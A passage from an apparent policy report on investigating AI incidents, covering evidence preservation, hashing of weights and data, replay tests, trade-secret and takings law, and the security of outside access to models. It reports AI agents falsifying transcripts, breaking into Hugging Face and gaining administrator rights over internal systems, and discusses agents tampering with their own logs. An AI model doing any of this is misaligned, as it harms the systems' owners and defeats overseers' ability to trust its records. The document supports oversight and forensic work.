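They may have missed some, though, because the AI agents that searched for falsified records overlooked at least one case that the investigators knew about. A more thorough forgery would be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable forgeries, there should be signs of intermediate attempts, and they found none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same transcripts.

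Developers should therefore store logs where the agents they record cannot reach them. Investigators should also compare the logs with records held by someone else. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in this way. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Both companies had also found the same account on an outside service.

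The transcripts did not record the time of each action either. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate times from clues such as an agent checking the date. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two important events. Software can avoid this problem by recording the time of each action, with almost no overhead.

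### Legal duties to preserve evidence

In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be long before one is filed. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept, failed to take reasonable steps to preserve and cannot replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

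The New York Times case shows how difficult it is to decide what to keep. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that it already had tens of billions of conversations, more than enough for a representative sample. Wang (2025) noted in *Order* that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the conversations. Even a large sample of the remaining logs would then understate how often users got around the paywall.

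OpenAI replied that the newspapers had no evidence that users behaved this way. It also argued that the theory could not apply to API customers, who cannot choose which logs to delete. The second argument is strong, but the district judge upheld the order in June, calling selective deletion a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Wang had also asked for a way to tell whether the two groups of logs differed, and she endorsed OpenAI's proposal for a sampling test. The test is the better solution because it replaces speculation about users with a measurement.

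The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to save new logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already saved, but not logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. OpenAI denies violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December.

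Aviation has a simpler rule, which applies whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. After an accident, a US aircraft operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody. It may move wreckage only as far as necessary to rescue people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. Article 73 of the EU AI Act is narrower. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later analysis of an incident's causes.

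A similar duty for frontier developers should begin when staff detect a serious loss of control over a model, even if they don't yet know of any outside victim. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious network activity to agents in a cybersecurity test. The company didn't link its agents to Hugging Face until more than three weeks later. If the duty had begun only then, OpenAI could lawfully have deleted many of the relevant records in the meantime.

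### Fingerprints for weights and data

A developer can make a commitment to a file by recording its hash, the same kind of fingerprint that enclaves use to identify software. An outsider who did not see the file at the time can later use the hash to check that it has not changed. Nobody has published a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under SHA-256, a common hash function.

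For a two-terabyte weights file, the process would be:

1. On the day the model goes into service, the developer hashes the file. At one gigabyte a second, this takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.
2. The developer sends the fingerprint to an outside body, which records the date.
3. After an incident, the investigator hashes the file that the developer supplies and compares the two fingerprints.

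A match proves that the file is identical to the one the developer hashed on the earlier date, so the developer cannot repair the weights after an incident and present them as the originals. The developer could also hash training data, logs and system prompts. It should add a long random number to a short file, such as a system prompt, before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the text and check the guess against the hash.

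A matching hash does not prove that this model file served the users in question, since the developer could have hashed one model and run another. It also doesn't prove that a record is true, because an agent could have falsified a transcript before the developer hashed it.

Fingerprints can differ even when nobody has tampered with the weights. Saving the same weights in another format changes the fingerprint, and so does encrypting them with a new key, which OpenAI has begun to do with its research checkpoints. The developer should therefore hash the unencrypted weights and record the format.

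### Linking the file to the incident

The simplest way to show which model served a user is for the developer to record the fingerprint of the loaded weights with every response. Attestation from an enclave would make that record harder to fake. If the developer did neither, the investigator can replay the logged inputs and see whether the preserved model gives the same answers.

Rerunning a prompt often fails to reproduce the original output exactly, even with the right weights. Rounding varies slightly with how many other requests the chips are handling, and this can change which word the model chooses. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. Modified software made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more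 slowly.

A more forgiving test is to give the preserved model the whole logged conversation, including the answer, and measure the probability it assigns to each token. If the developer saved the original probabilities, the new ones should match closely. The tools don't need to be run again, because the transcript already contains their results. But the test can only support the claim that the model wrote the words in the log, not that a tool did what the log records.

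Storing probabilities or activations for every conversation could take a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) compresses activations into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a million-token transcript would need about 8 megabytes. In tests on open-weight models, it detected changes to the model, prompt and numerical precision without false alarms. But the developer has to save the compressed activations when the model runs, so the method cannot help with older incidents.

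Investigators can test whether a service has substituted a different model using only queries to it. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from commercial services with answers from a trusted copy of the model. With about ten samples per prompt, their best test had a median detection rate of 77% across various alterations to the model. They also checked 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 had a different pattern of answers from Meta's published weights.

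For a closed model, the investigator would need the preserved weights as the trusted copy. The test only checks what a service is running now, not what it ran on the day of the incident. A developer that recognised the test could send those queries to the expected model and all other queries to a different one. Beers and Toner list protection against swapped models and deleted logs as a possible future feature of OpenMined's tools.

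### Proving which data trained the model

An investigator who has the right weights may still receive the wrong training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data" to check for this. The developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the code, the data in order and the random seed. The verifier then chooses some stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training for each and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

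Another check takes less compute because it requires running the model but not retraining it. Models temporarily fit recent examples unusually well. If the developer says certain examples came just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should therefore do better on them than on similar examples from later in training.

Choi and colleagues tested their methods on small language models, including a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Cost would be a problem at larger scales. Repeating 1% of a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million, and 120 bad examples could easily fall outside that 1%. Fine-tuning like the health chatbot's costs several hundred dollars per run, so the investigator could repeat all of it.

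A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove the result of a computation on committed files without showing anyone the files. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues used such proofs on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, first to show that particular data had produced particular weights and then to answer auditors' questions about both. The method hides the weights and data but reveals the model's architecture.

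Proofs about running a finished model have been produced for larger models than proofs about training. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one run of a model with a trillion weights would take about 19 hours on the same hardware. That might be worthwhile for a single disputed answer, but not for thousands of test questions. As of late 2026, no developer appears to have published a proof of training data or a zero-knowledge audit for a frontier model, so for now investigators will have to rely mainly on commitments and replay.

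### Estimating how much is missing

Commitments show whether a file has changed but not whether the developer supplied every relevant file. An investigator can estimate how much is missing by drawing random items from one set of records and looking for them in another.

Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts to find which agent wrote each one. It traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a particular agent, but could not trace the last one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of message-board activity because many transcripts had gaps.

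An earlier version of this check had shown that OpenAI's first selection of about 285 transcripts was weak. Wijk and colleagues could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack, although OpenAI later found six. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and concluded that the selection contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty even if every item turns up. If a fraction *p* of all the items is missing, the chance that 100 random checks find none missing is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this to 5% gives

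*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so up to about 3% could still be missing at 95% confidence. With roughly 63,000 messages on the board, that would be about 1,900. Getting the limit down to 1% would take about 300 checks with nothing missing.

The actual check left one message untraced, which raises the limit to about 4.7%. This supports the estimate of over 95%, though "well over" depends on accepting the six less exact matches. If only the 93 exact matches count, the transcripts might have captured as little as 87% of the activity. A separate method suggested that gaps had removed only 3–4%, which makes the investigators' figure of a bit over 90% plausible.

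Sampling also can't find what is missing from both sets of records. It would miss an agent that never posted on the board, or a message that someone deleted before OpenAI copied the board. Investigators should therefore compare the transcripts with an independent list, such as the record of every run that the developer's computers started. They should also draw the sample themselves and remember that the most important message might be in the missing 3%.

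### The risk of keeping the evidence

Preserving a model can be dangerous. A model that has broken into another company's systems might do so again if someone restarted it carelessly, and a thief could steal the stored copy. Deleting every copy would remove those risks, but it would also prevent new experiments on the model. The protection would be more limited than it seems, because the developer would probably still have the data and methods to train a similar one.

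A reasonable compromise is to keep an encrypted copy offline and divide the key between the developer and an outside custodian, so that neither can open it alone. The law should set a date for reviewing whether to keep the copy. Storage costs are not an obstacle, since the cheapest cloud archives typically charge about $1 per terabyte a month. At that price, storing 50 checkpoints of two terabytes each would cost about $100 a month.

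The case against keeping personal data is stronger. People discuss illnesses, relationships and confidential business with chatbots, and the 2025 order made OpenAI keep conversations that users had chosen to delete.

After an incident, a narrower order would usually be enough. The developer could keep conversations with the affected model from the relevant dates, plus a random sample of others for comparison, and delete them when the investigation ends. For the rest, it could keep only salted fingerprints. The developer could use a fingerprint to confirm that a user's exact copy of a deleted conversation was genuine, but not to restore the conversation.

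## Trade secrets and confidentiality rules

A developer could preserve all the evidence of an incident and still refuse to show it to outsiders on the grounds that it contains trade secrets. What an investigator may see and what the public may read are separate questions, because an investigator bound to confidentiality can examine a trade secret without revealing it, while publication permanently ends its secrecy.

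The leading court case on AI trade secrets is about publishing a summary of training data, and nobody in it has asked to inspect the data itself. AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it "hands competitors a roadmap" to how xAI builds its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

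### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law protects business, scientific and technical information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive sets similar conditions, and adds that a collection of information can be secret because of how it is assembled, even if people in the field know the individual parts.

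Developers have the clearest trade secret claim over model weights, because a rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it and because developers guard the files closely. A developer loses that claim if it publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1.

A public web page used as training data isn't a secret, but the list of pages a developer chose might be. xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2026) summarises xAI's argument that good data are central to a model's performance and that developers therefore invest heavily in finding them. This argument supports protecting the collection, but gives little reason to protect a single example conversation that contains an error, such as a misplaced decimal point.

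A data mixture is the proportion in which a developer combines different kinds of training data. Meta reported that Llama 3's mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. For a closed model, such figures could well be a trade secret. They are much easier to steal than two terabytes of weights because an investigator can memorise them, so a ban on copying files does little to protect them.

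Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific training instructions a competitor could follow than for general descriptions of their training methods. The formula a grader uses to score answers would probably qualify, but the fact that the developer uses a grader would not. A failed method can also qualify, because a rival who learns of the failure can avoid repeating it.

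Incident logs usually have the weakest claim to trade secret protection. A developer may want to hide that its agents broke into another company's systems, but disclosure would hurt it mainly because customers and regulators would find out, not because rivals could use the information. The model's written reasoning is an exception, because a rival could train its own model on long passages. This gives some support to OpenAI's decision to limit how much of this reasoning METR's investigators could quote, but it would not justify removing a timeline of the attack.

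### The objection and its three premises

In June 2026 NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to an earlier draft bill from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, saying that the bill's audits and data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In its 2025 comments on a national AI plan, Google asked the US government to oppose disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors duplicate products or show adversaries how to get around safeguards. It said that overly broad rules bring little public benefit.

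Applied to an incident investigation, the objection needs three premises:

1. The material the investigator wants is a trade secret.
2. Showing it to the investigator puts its value at risk.
3. The likely loss is greater than the benefit to the public.

The first premise is true of weights and many training methods, but companies often assert it without giving details. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. However, xAI had not claimed that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal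 complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals".

A company in xAI's position cannot describe a secret precisely in public without giving it away. Courts therefore accept precise descriptions under seal. An investigator could similarly ask the developer for a confidential list of the secrets it claims and what a rival could do with each.

The second premise has little support in law. In a 1984 decision about pesticide data, the Supreme Court said that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The protection continues when the owner shares the secret with people who have that duty, as developers routinely do with employees and contractors.

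A legal right to secrecy doesn't prevent leaks. Employees leave for rivals, and in August 2025 xAI filed a trade-secret lawsuit against a former engineer. A few investigators would add little to the number of people who already know a large developer's secrets. But they create an unusual risk, because the same specialists may examine several competitors. METR had people working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and someone who has learned one company's data mixture can't forget it when talking to the other. Investigators could reasonably agree not to do development work for a rival for a year or two afterwards.

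Whether the third premise holds depends on the case. The loss depends on how old the secret is and who learns it, while the benefit depends on whether other developers are likely to make the same mistake. xAI argues that the public would find details of its training data largely unintelligible. Even if that is true of most customers, an investigator looking for the source of a wrong dose would know how to use those details.

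According to Hattingh, one point in xAI's favour is that disclosure to regulators, rather than to everyone, might satisfy some of the public interest. This is a good argument against making companies publish their data, but it also supports giving investigators confidential access and largely undermines the claim that trade secrets justify refusing it.

### The copyright motive

Critics suspect that some developers worry more about lawsuits than about competitors, and Harrington and Vermeulen listed legal risk among the reasons for the lack of access to training data. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether datasets include copyrighted works or personal information, and a truthful disclosure could help a plaintiff. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors indicates how much money may be at stake.

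*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) opposes xAI's lawsuit and compares the company to food, drug and car manufacturers that resisted earlier disclosure laws. It also notes that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset, and that the public knows this only because outsiders could examine the dataset.

A company can have a valuable secret and also fear lawsuits, so the fear doesn't prove that its trade-secrecy claim is a pretext. But the two concerns deserve different treatment, because trade-secret law mainly protects a company's lead over its competitors and probably doesn't cover the value of avoiding a copyright claim.

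Developers would have less fear of lawsuits, and so less reason to keep investigators away from their data, if the law limited how others could use an investigation's findings. Federal law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the parties can still obtain the underlying facts through discovery. A similar rule for AI incidents would leave copyright owners with every right they have now. Developers would still have some fear of lawsuits, because copyright owners could learn from a published report where to look.

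### Disclosure as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It sued because the law allowed the EPA to publish some of the data and to use them in assessing rivals' products. The Court decided that the answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

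- Before October 1972, the law did not say whether the EPA could disclose the safety data. Monsanto had no guarantee of secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law said openly that the EPA could publish health and safety data. Companies that submitted data knew the terms, so disclosure was not a taking.

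A legislature that wants to let investigators publish secrets should therefore say so before developers hand over any evidence. It should also be careful about promising developers complete secrecy in return for their cooperation, because breaking that promise could be expensive.

At worst, a takings claim would probably make publication expensive. The Court held that Monsanto could seek compensation for any taking, and that the lower court had been wrong to stop the EPA from applying the law. If a claim against the federal government succeeded, the government would normally have to pay, but the publication could go ahead.

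Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, thought that publishing the pre-1972 data would be a taking, but wanted more facts before deciding whether the EPA's internal use of the data would be one too. That use helped the EPA judge competitors' applications, which threatened Monsanto's interests more directly than an accident investigation would.

The most important recent decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to report the reasons for large price increases, and it can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The state had received thousands of claimed secrets but never used this power. The federal appeals court upheld the law because companies knew the conditions when they chose to sell in Oregon. It added that publishing part of a collection might leave much of its value intact,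 which supports redacting a report instead of suppressing it.

This ruling rejected a challenge to the whole law but left open claims about particular disclosures. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry group that brought the case, overstated the decision when it told the Supreme Court that a manufacturer can never claim a taking under it. Moreno (2026), in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, reported in June that the Supreme Court had asked the federal government whether to take the case. A reversal would make it riskier for any public body to publish a company's secrets.

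The Monsanto and drug company decisions treat disclosure as a condition of selling in a heavily regulated market. AI developers can argue that, unlike Monsanto and the drug companies, they don't need a licence to sell their products. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in wasn't for sale at all. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary crop as a special benefit that could justify taking part of the crop.

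Hattingh still expects xAI to struggle, because AI regulation was at an early stage when the company collected its data and xAI had little reason to assume that no disclosure rule would follow. He accepts that California has a weaker case where AB 2013 reaches back to models released since 2022, because a developer can't withdraw from a market retroactively. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on November 18.

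A confidential inspection gives a developer much less to complain about, because its secrets stay hidden from rivals. It also weakens xAI's other main argument, that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, because letting an investigator read a file does not require a company to tell the public anything. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on the First Amendment argument could undermine the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

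The speech argument affects who should publish the results. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit noted that courts have repeatedly treated state publication of what companies report as a narrower measure than making companies publish it themselves. The FRONTIER Act would make developers post their verifiers' reports on their own websites. An investigation board that published its own reports would be safer from a speech challenge.

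### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements also protect software secrets. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from demanding access to source code owned by a company from another member country as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code.

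The clause would obstruct few incident investigations. It restricts how Canada treats OpenAI, but not how the US government does. It concerns conditions for doing business, while an investigator's demand comes after something has gone wrong. Training data are clearly not source code, and weights probably aren't either, since no programmer wrote them. But the clause would cover the training scripts, which an investigator may well need in order to repeat an experiment.

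The agreement also has an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. According to a footnote, this does not affect the code's status as a trade secret. The negotiators therefore drew the same distinction between seeing a trade secret and publishing it that the Supreme Court's reasoning supports.

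The exception refers to a regulatory body or judicial authority, which creates a problem for private investigators. If Canada wanted a nonprofit like METR to examine an American company's code, it would be wise to appoint the nonprofit to work for a regulator. The word "specific" may also make the exception easier to use to investigate a particular incident than to conduct a yearly audit.

The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that includes Canada, Japan and Britain, has a similar ban but no express exception for investigations, so its members would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. The United States is not a member, so American developers could use the ban only through subsidiaries in member countries, if at all.

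### Rules for the people who see the secrets

Non-disclosure agreements are the most common safeguard. An agreement can cover one named secret and expire when that secret loses its value, but a developer can also write it so broadly that an investigator can't report the findings. A fair agreement would list the protected information, state that the cause of the incident is not confidential merely because it is embarrassing, and let investigators report suspected crimes. US trade-secret law already protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

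Federal officials who reveal a company's secrets without legal authority also commit a crime under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905). They can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. The Supreme Court said in the Monsanto case that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality, because it punishes only disclosures that no other law authorises. Congress can therefore let an agency publish a secret without changing the Act.

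Section 1905 generally doesn't apply to outside experts, which is a serious gap because few government employees can run a frontier model. The pesticide law that Monsanto challenged has a criminal penalty that covers contractors as well as officials. An AI investigation law should include the same provision, so that developers couldn't argue that private specialists face lighter penalties for a leak than civil servants do.

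Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it for the original purpose. The deletion rule protects companies, but it could prevent a second team from checking the first team's work years later. To avoid this, the developer or a neutral custodian should have to keep the original data.

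### Who decides what the public reads

All these rules let somebody see the secret. They differ most in who has the last word on publication.

Section 1114(b) of title 49 lets the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) share a trade secret with another federal agency for official use, with a congressional committee responsible for the subject, or with a court that will keep it confidential. The Board can also release the secret to the public to protect health and safety. Justia's *2011 US Code* (2011) requires the Board to first notify the company and let it comment in writing or in a closed session, unless the delay would endanger people. According to Counsel Stack's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, Congress extended the rule in 2024 to other confidential business information.

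Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer makes the first redactions to a verifier's report. It can remove trade secrets, details of its cybersecurity and risk-prevention mechanisms, and information whose release would endanger public safety or national security, but only as far as reasonably necessary. The published version must describe what kind of material was removed and justify each redaction.

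If the under secretary for AI security, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the under secretary has 30 days to review it. This improves on the voluntary agreements, under which nobody outside the company could overrule a redaction. But neither the verifier who wrote the report nor a victim can formally start a review. The bill also exempts the full text from freedom of information requests, so the public can't get it that way.

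| Rule or agreement | Who has the last word on publication? | Could a secret cause be published against the developer's wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July 2026 agreement with METR | OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's terms for METR staff with employee-like access | METR on the findings; Anthropic on narrowly defined redactions | Only outside those redactions, though METR can publicly question them |
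| Protective order in a lawsuit | The judge | Yes, if the judge lifts the restriction |
| FTC investigation | The FTC | No, because the law forbids it to publish trade secrets |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The authority, within its duty of confidentiality | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer, unless an official asks the under secretary for a review | Probably not, if the trade secret is genuine |
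| NTSB statute | The Board, after notifying the company | Yes, to protect health and safety |
| Pesticide law after 1978 | The head of the EPA | Yes, if necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk |

In the last two cases, a company can probably ask a court to review the agency's decision. The important difference is that a public body, rather than the company under investigation, weighs the secret against the danger.

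### When the cause is itself a secret

Suppose the health chatbot's developer has a secret training method that rewards answers users don't follow with another question. The method makes the chatbot popular and cheaper to run, but it also teaches the chatbot to state a dose firmly instead of asking about the patient's age or weight. An investigator retrains an earlier checkpoint with and without the method, and only the models trained with it recommend the dangerous dose.

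The investigator has to see the whole method, including the reward formula, because they could not run the experiment without it. A duty of confidentiality and a temporary ban on working for rivals would protect the developer well enough.

The report can usually leave out the formula. It could say that the developer rewarded answers that ended conversations, and that this made the model guess at doses. Patients and doctors would learn which versions to avoid, and other developers would know what kind of reward to check. Hattingh similarly points out that a company can say it filters its training data without revealing a valuable new filtering method.

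The case is harder if that single sentence gives the secret away, for example because no competitor has thought of the idea and any good team could build it from the description. The investigator could then publish the 500 questions that expose the fault but withhold its cause, so that other developers could test their models without learning the method. These tests would catch wrong doses, but not the bad legal or financial advice that the same reward might produce. They also would not warn a developer that was about to invent the method independently.

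If the questions alone would leave people in danger, a public body should be able to publish the cause. The NTSB's rule would allow this. The pesticide law fits even better because it deals specifically with secret manufacturing processes. It normally keeps them confidential but lets the EPA disclose them when necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

The FRONTIER Act has no such exception. The under secretary would only consider whether a redaction was reasonably necessary to protect a trade secret, and a redaction would always pass that test when the secret was also the cause of the incident. Congress could fix this by adding the NTSB's health and safety clause to the bill. If a court later decided that publication was a taking, the government would have to pay for the method's lost value, which would presumably be lower once the public knew that the method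 had caused a chatbot to guess at doses.

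## Security risks of outside access to weights and training data

Developers have a separate security objection to outside access that would apply even if every investigator were honest. Confidentiality rules deter people who fear being caught and punished, but they do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into an investigator's laptop.

The security argument against outside access is that nobody can get stolen weights back, and every extra person or computer with access gives thieves another way in. Investigators are also easier targets than developers because they have smaller security teams. On this argument, developers should refuse outside access or let investigators only query the model.

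### What a thief gets

In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. Meta could not get the copies back. It later chose to publish the weights of newer models, but a company that sells access to a closed model would have lost much more from such a leak.

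Someone who steals the weights can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, warns that this gives them an almost unlimited ability to abuse the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that leaked weights make it easier to extract confidential information from the training data.

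A stolen copy of the weights is a permanent loss. But if someone steals only an investigator's password, the developer can cancel it, and the thief loses access to the model.

### The attackers each security level should stop

The RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defines five security levels for protecting weights, each of which should stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before. Tlaie and Farrell describe the same five kinds of attacker in their work on outside evaluations. The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

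| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Developers do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, and a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, puts most of them between SL2 and SL3. If these estimates are right, a determined state could probably steal some developers' weights even if investigators were refused access, though investigators would still need to be careful.

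Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and they want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Under the draft, the weights would sit in an isolated part of a network with no outside connection. Anyone without the highest clearance would need a constant escort, and the developer would log everything they did. Staff could run only cryptographically signed code that had passed testing, and could not write and run code interactively near the weights.

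Under these rules, the dose experiment could still go ahead, because its nine training runs use the same code with different data. But an investigator who found nothing wrong with the 120 suspect examples could no longer try a new idea the same afternoon, because any new code would need approval first. Developers planning such facilities should decide now how an outside investigator would use them, and get common investigation tools tested and signed in advance.

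### Breaches at METR and at developers

METR is an obvious target because it has access to four leading developers' internal models. METR (2026) published an unusually frank account of two security incidents that year.

In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. A fault in the researcher's app turned off its login check, and an attacker stole a key for using publicly available models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests often produce heavy usage and partly because the developer had provided the credits for free and there was no spending limit.

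In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool that could reach unpublished test results. The results were supposed to come only from non-sensitive models but mistakenly included some outputs from private ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the flaw or saw any private data.

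METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added spending alerts where it can. Even so, the incidents support the claim that investigators can be easy targets. A larger company might also have missed the fault in the app, but it should have noticed $600,000 of stolen usage sooner.

The incidents did limited damage because of the kind of company data METR handled. Its list of this data includes model outputs, access keys and confidential information, but not weights. The March attacker got a key that METR could cancel. If METR had kept a copy of a frontier model on a compromised machine, the loss could have been permanent.

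Developers have also had breaches. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator rights over some of its internal systems.

The most relevant case involved an outside evaluator. In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. The group could use the model, but there is no sign that it obtained the weights.

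A model can also cause harm through an evaluator's mistake, even if no one steals it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* traces the three break-ins it disclosed on July 30 to a third party's misconfigured test environment, which gave Claude models internet access they should not have had. This risk is serious for investigators, who may need to restart a model precisely because it has already behaved dangerously. They should do so on an isolated system that the developer's security staff have checked.

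Nobody publishes the figures needed to compare how often investigators and developers lose control of sensitive material. Suppose 300 employees can already work with a model's weights, and three investigators join them. If each person is equally likely to be the source of a theft, the investigators add 1% to the risk. If each investigator is ten times as risky as an employee, they add 10%. A 10% increase might be acceptable after a serious incident, but it is enough to justify strict controls.

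### The RUSI taskforce's risk ratings

The most detailed attempt to match kinds of access to security risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. For that study, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and government, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025.

They defined seven categories of risk:

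- model theft, meaning that someone obtains a working copy
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about the training to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden behaviour
- bypassing the model's safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, such as a stolen password or key
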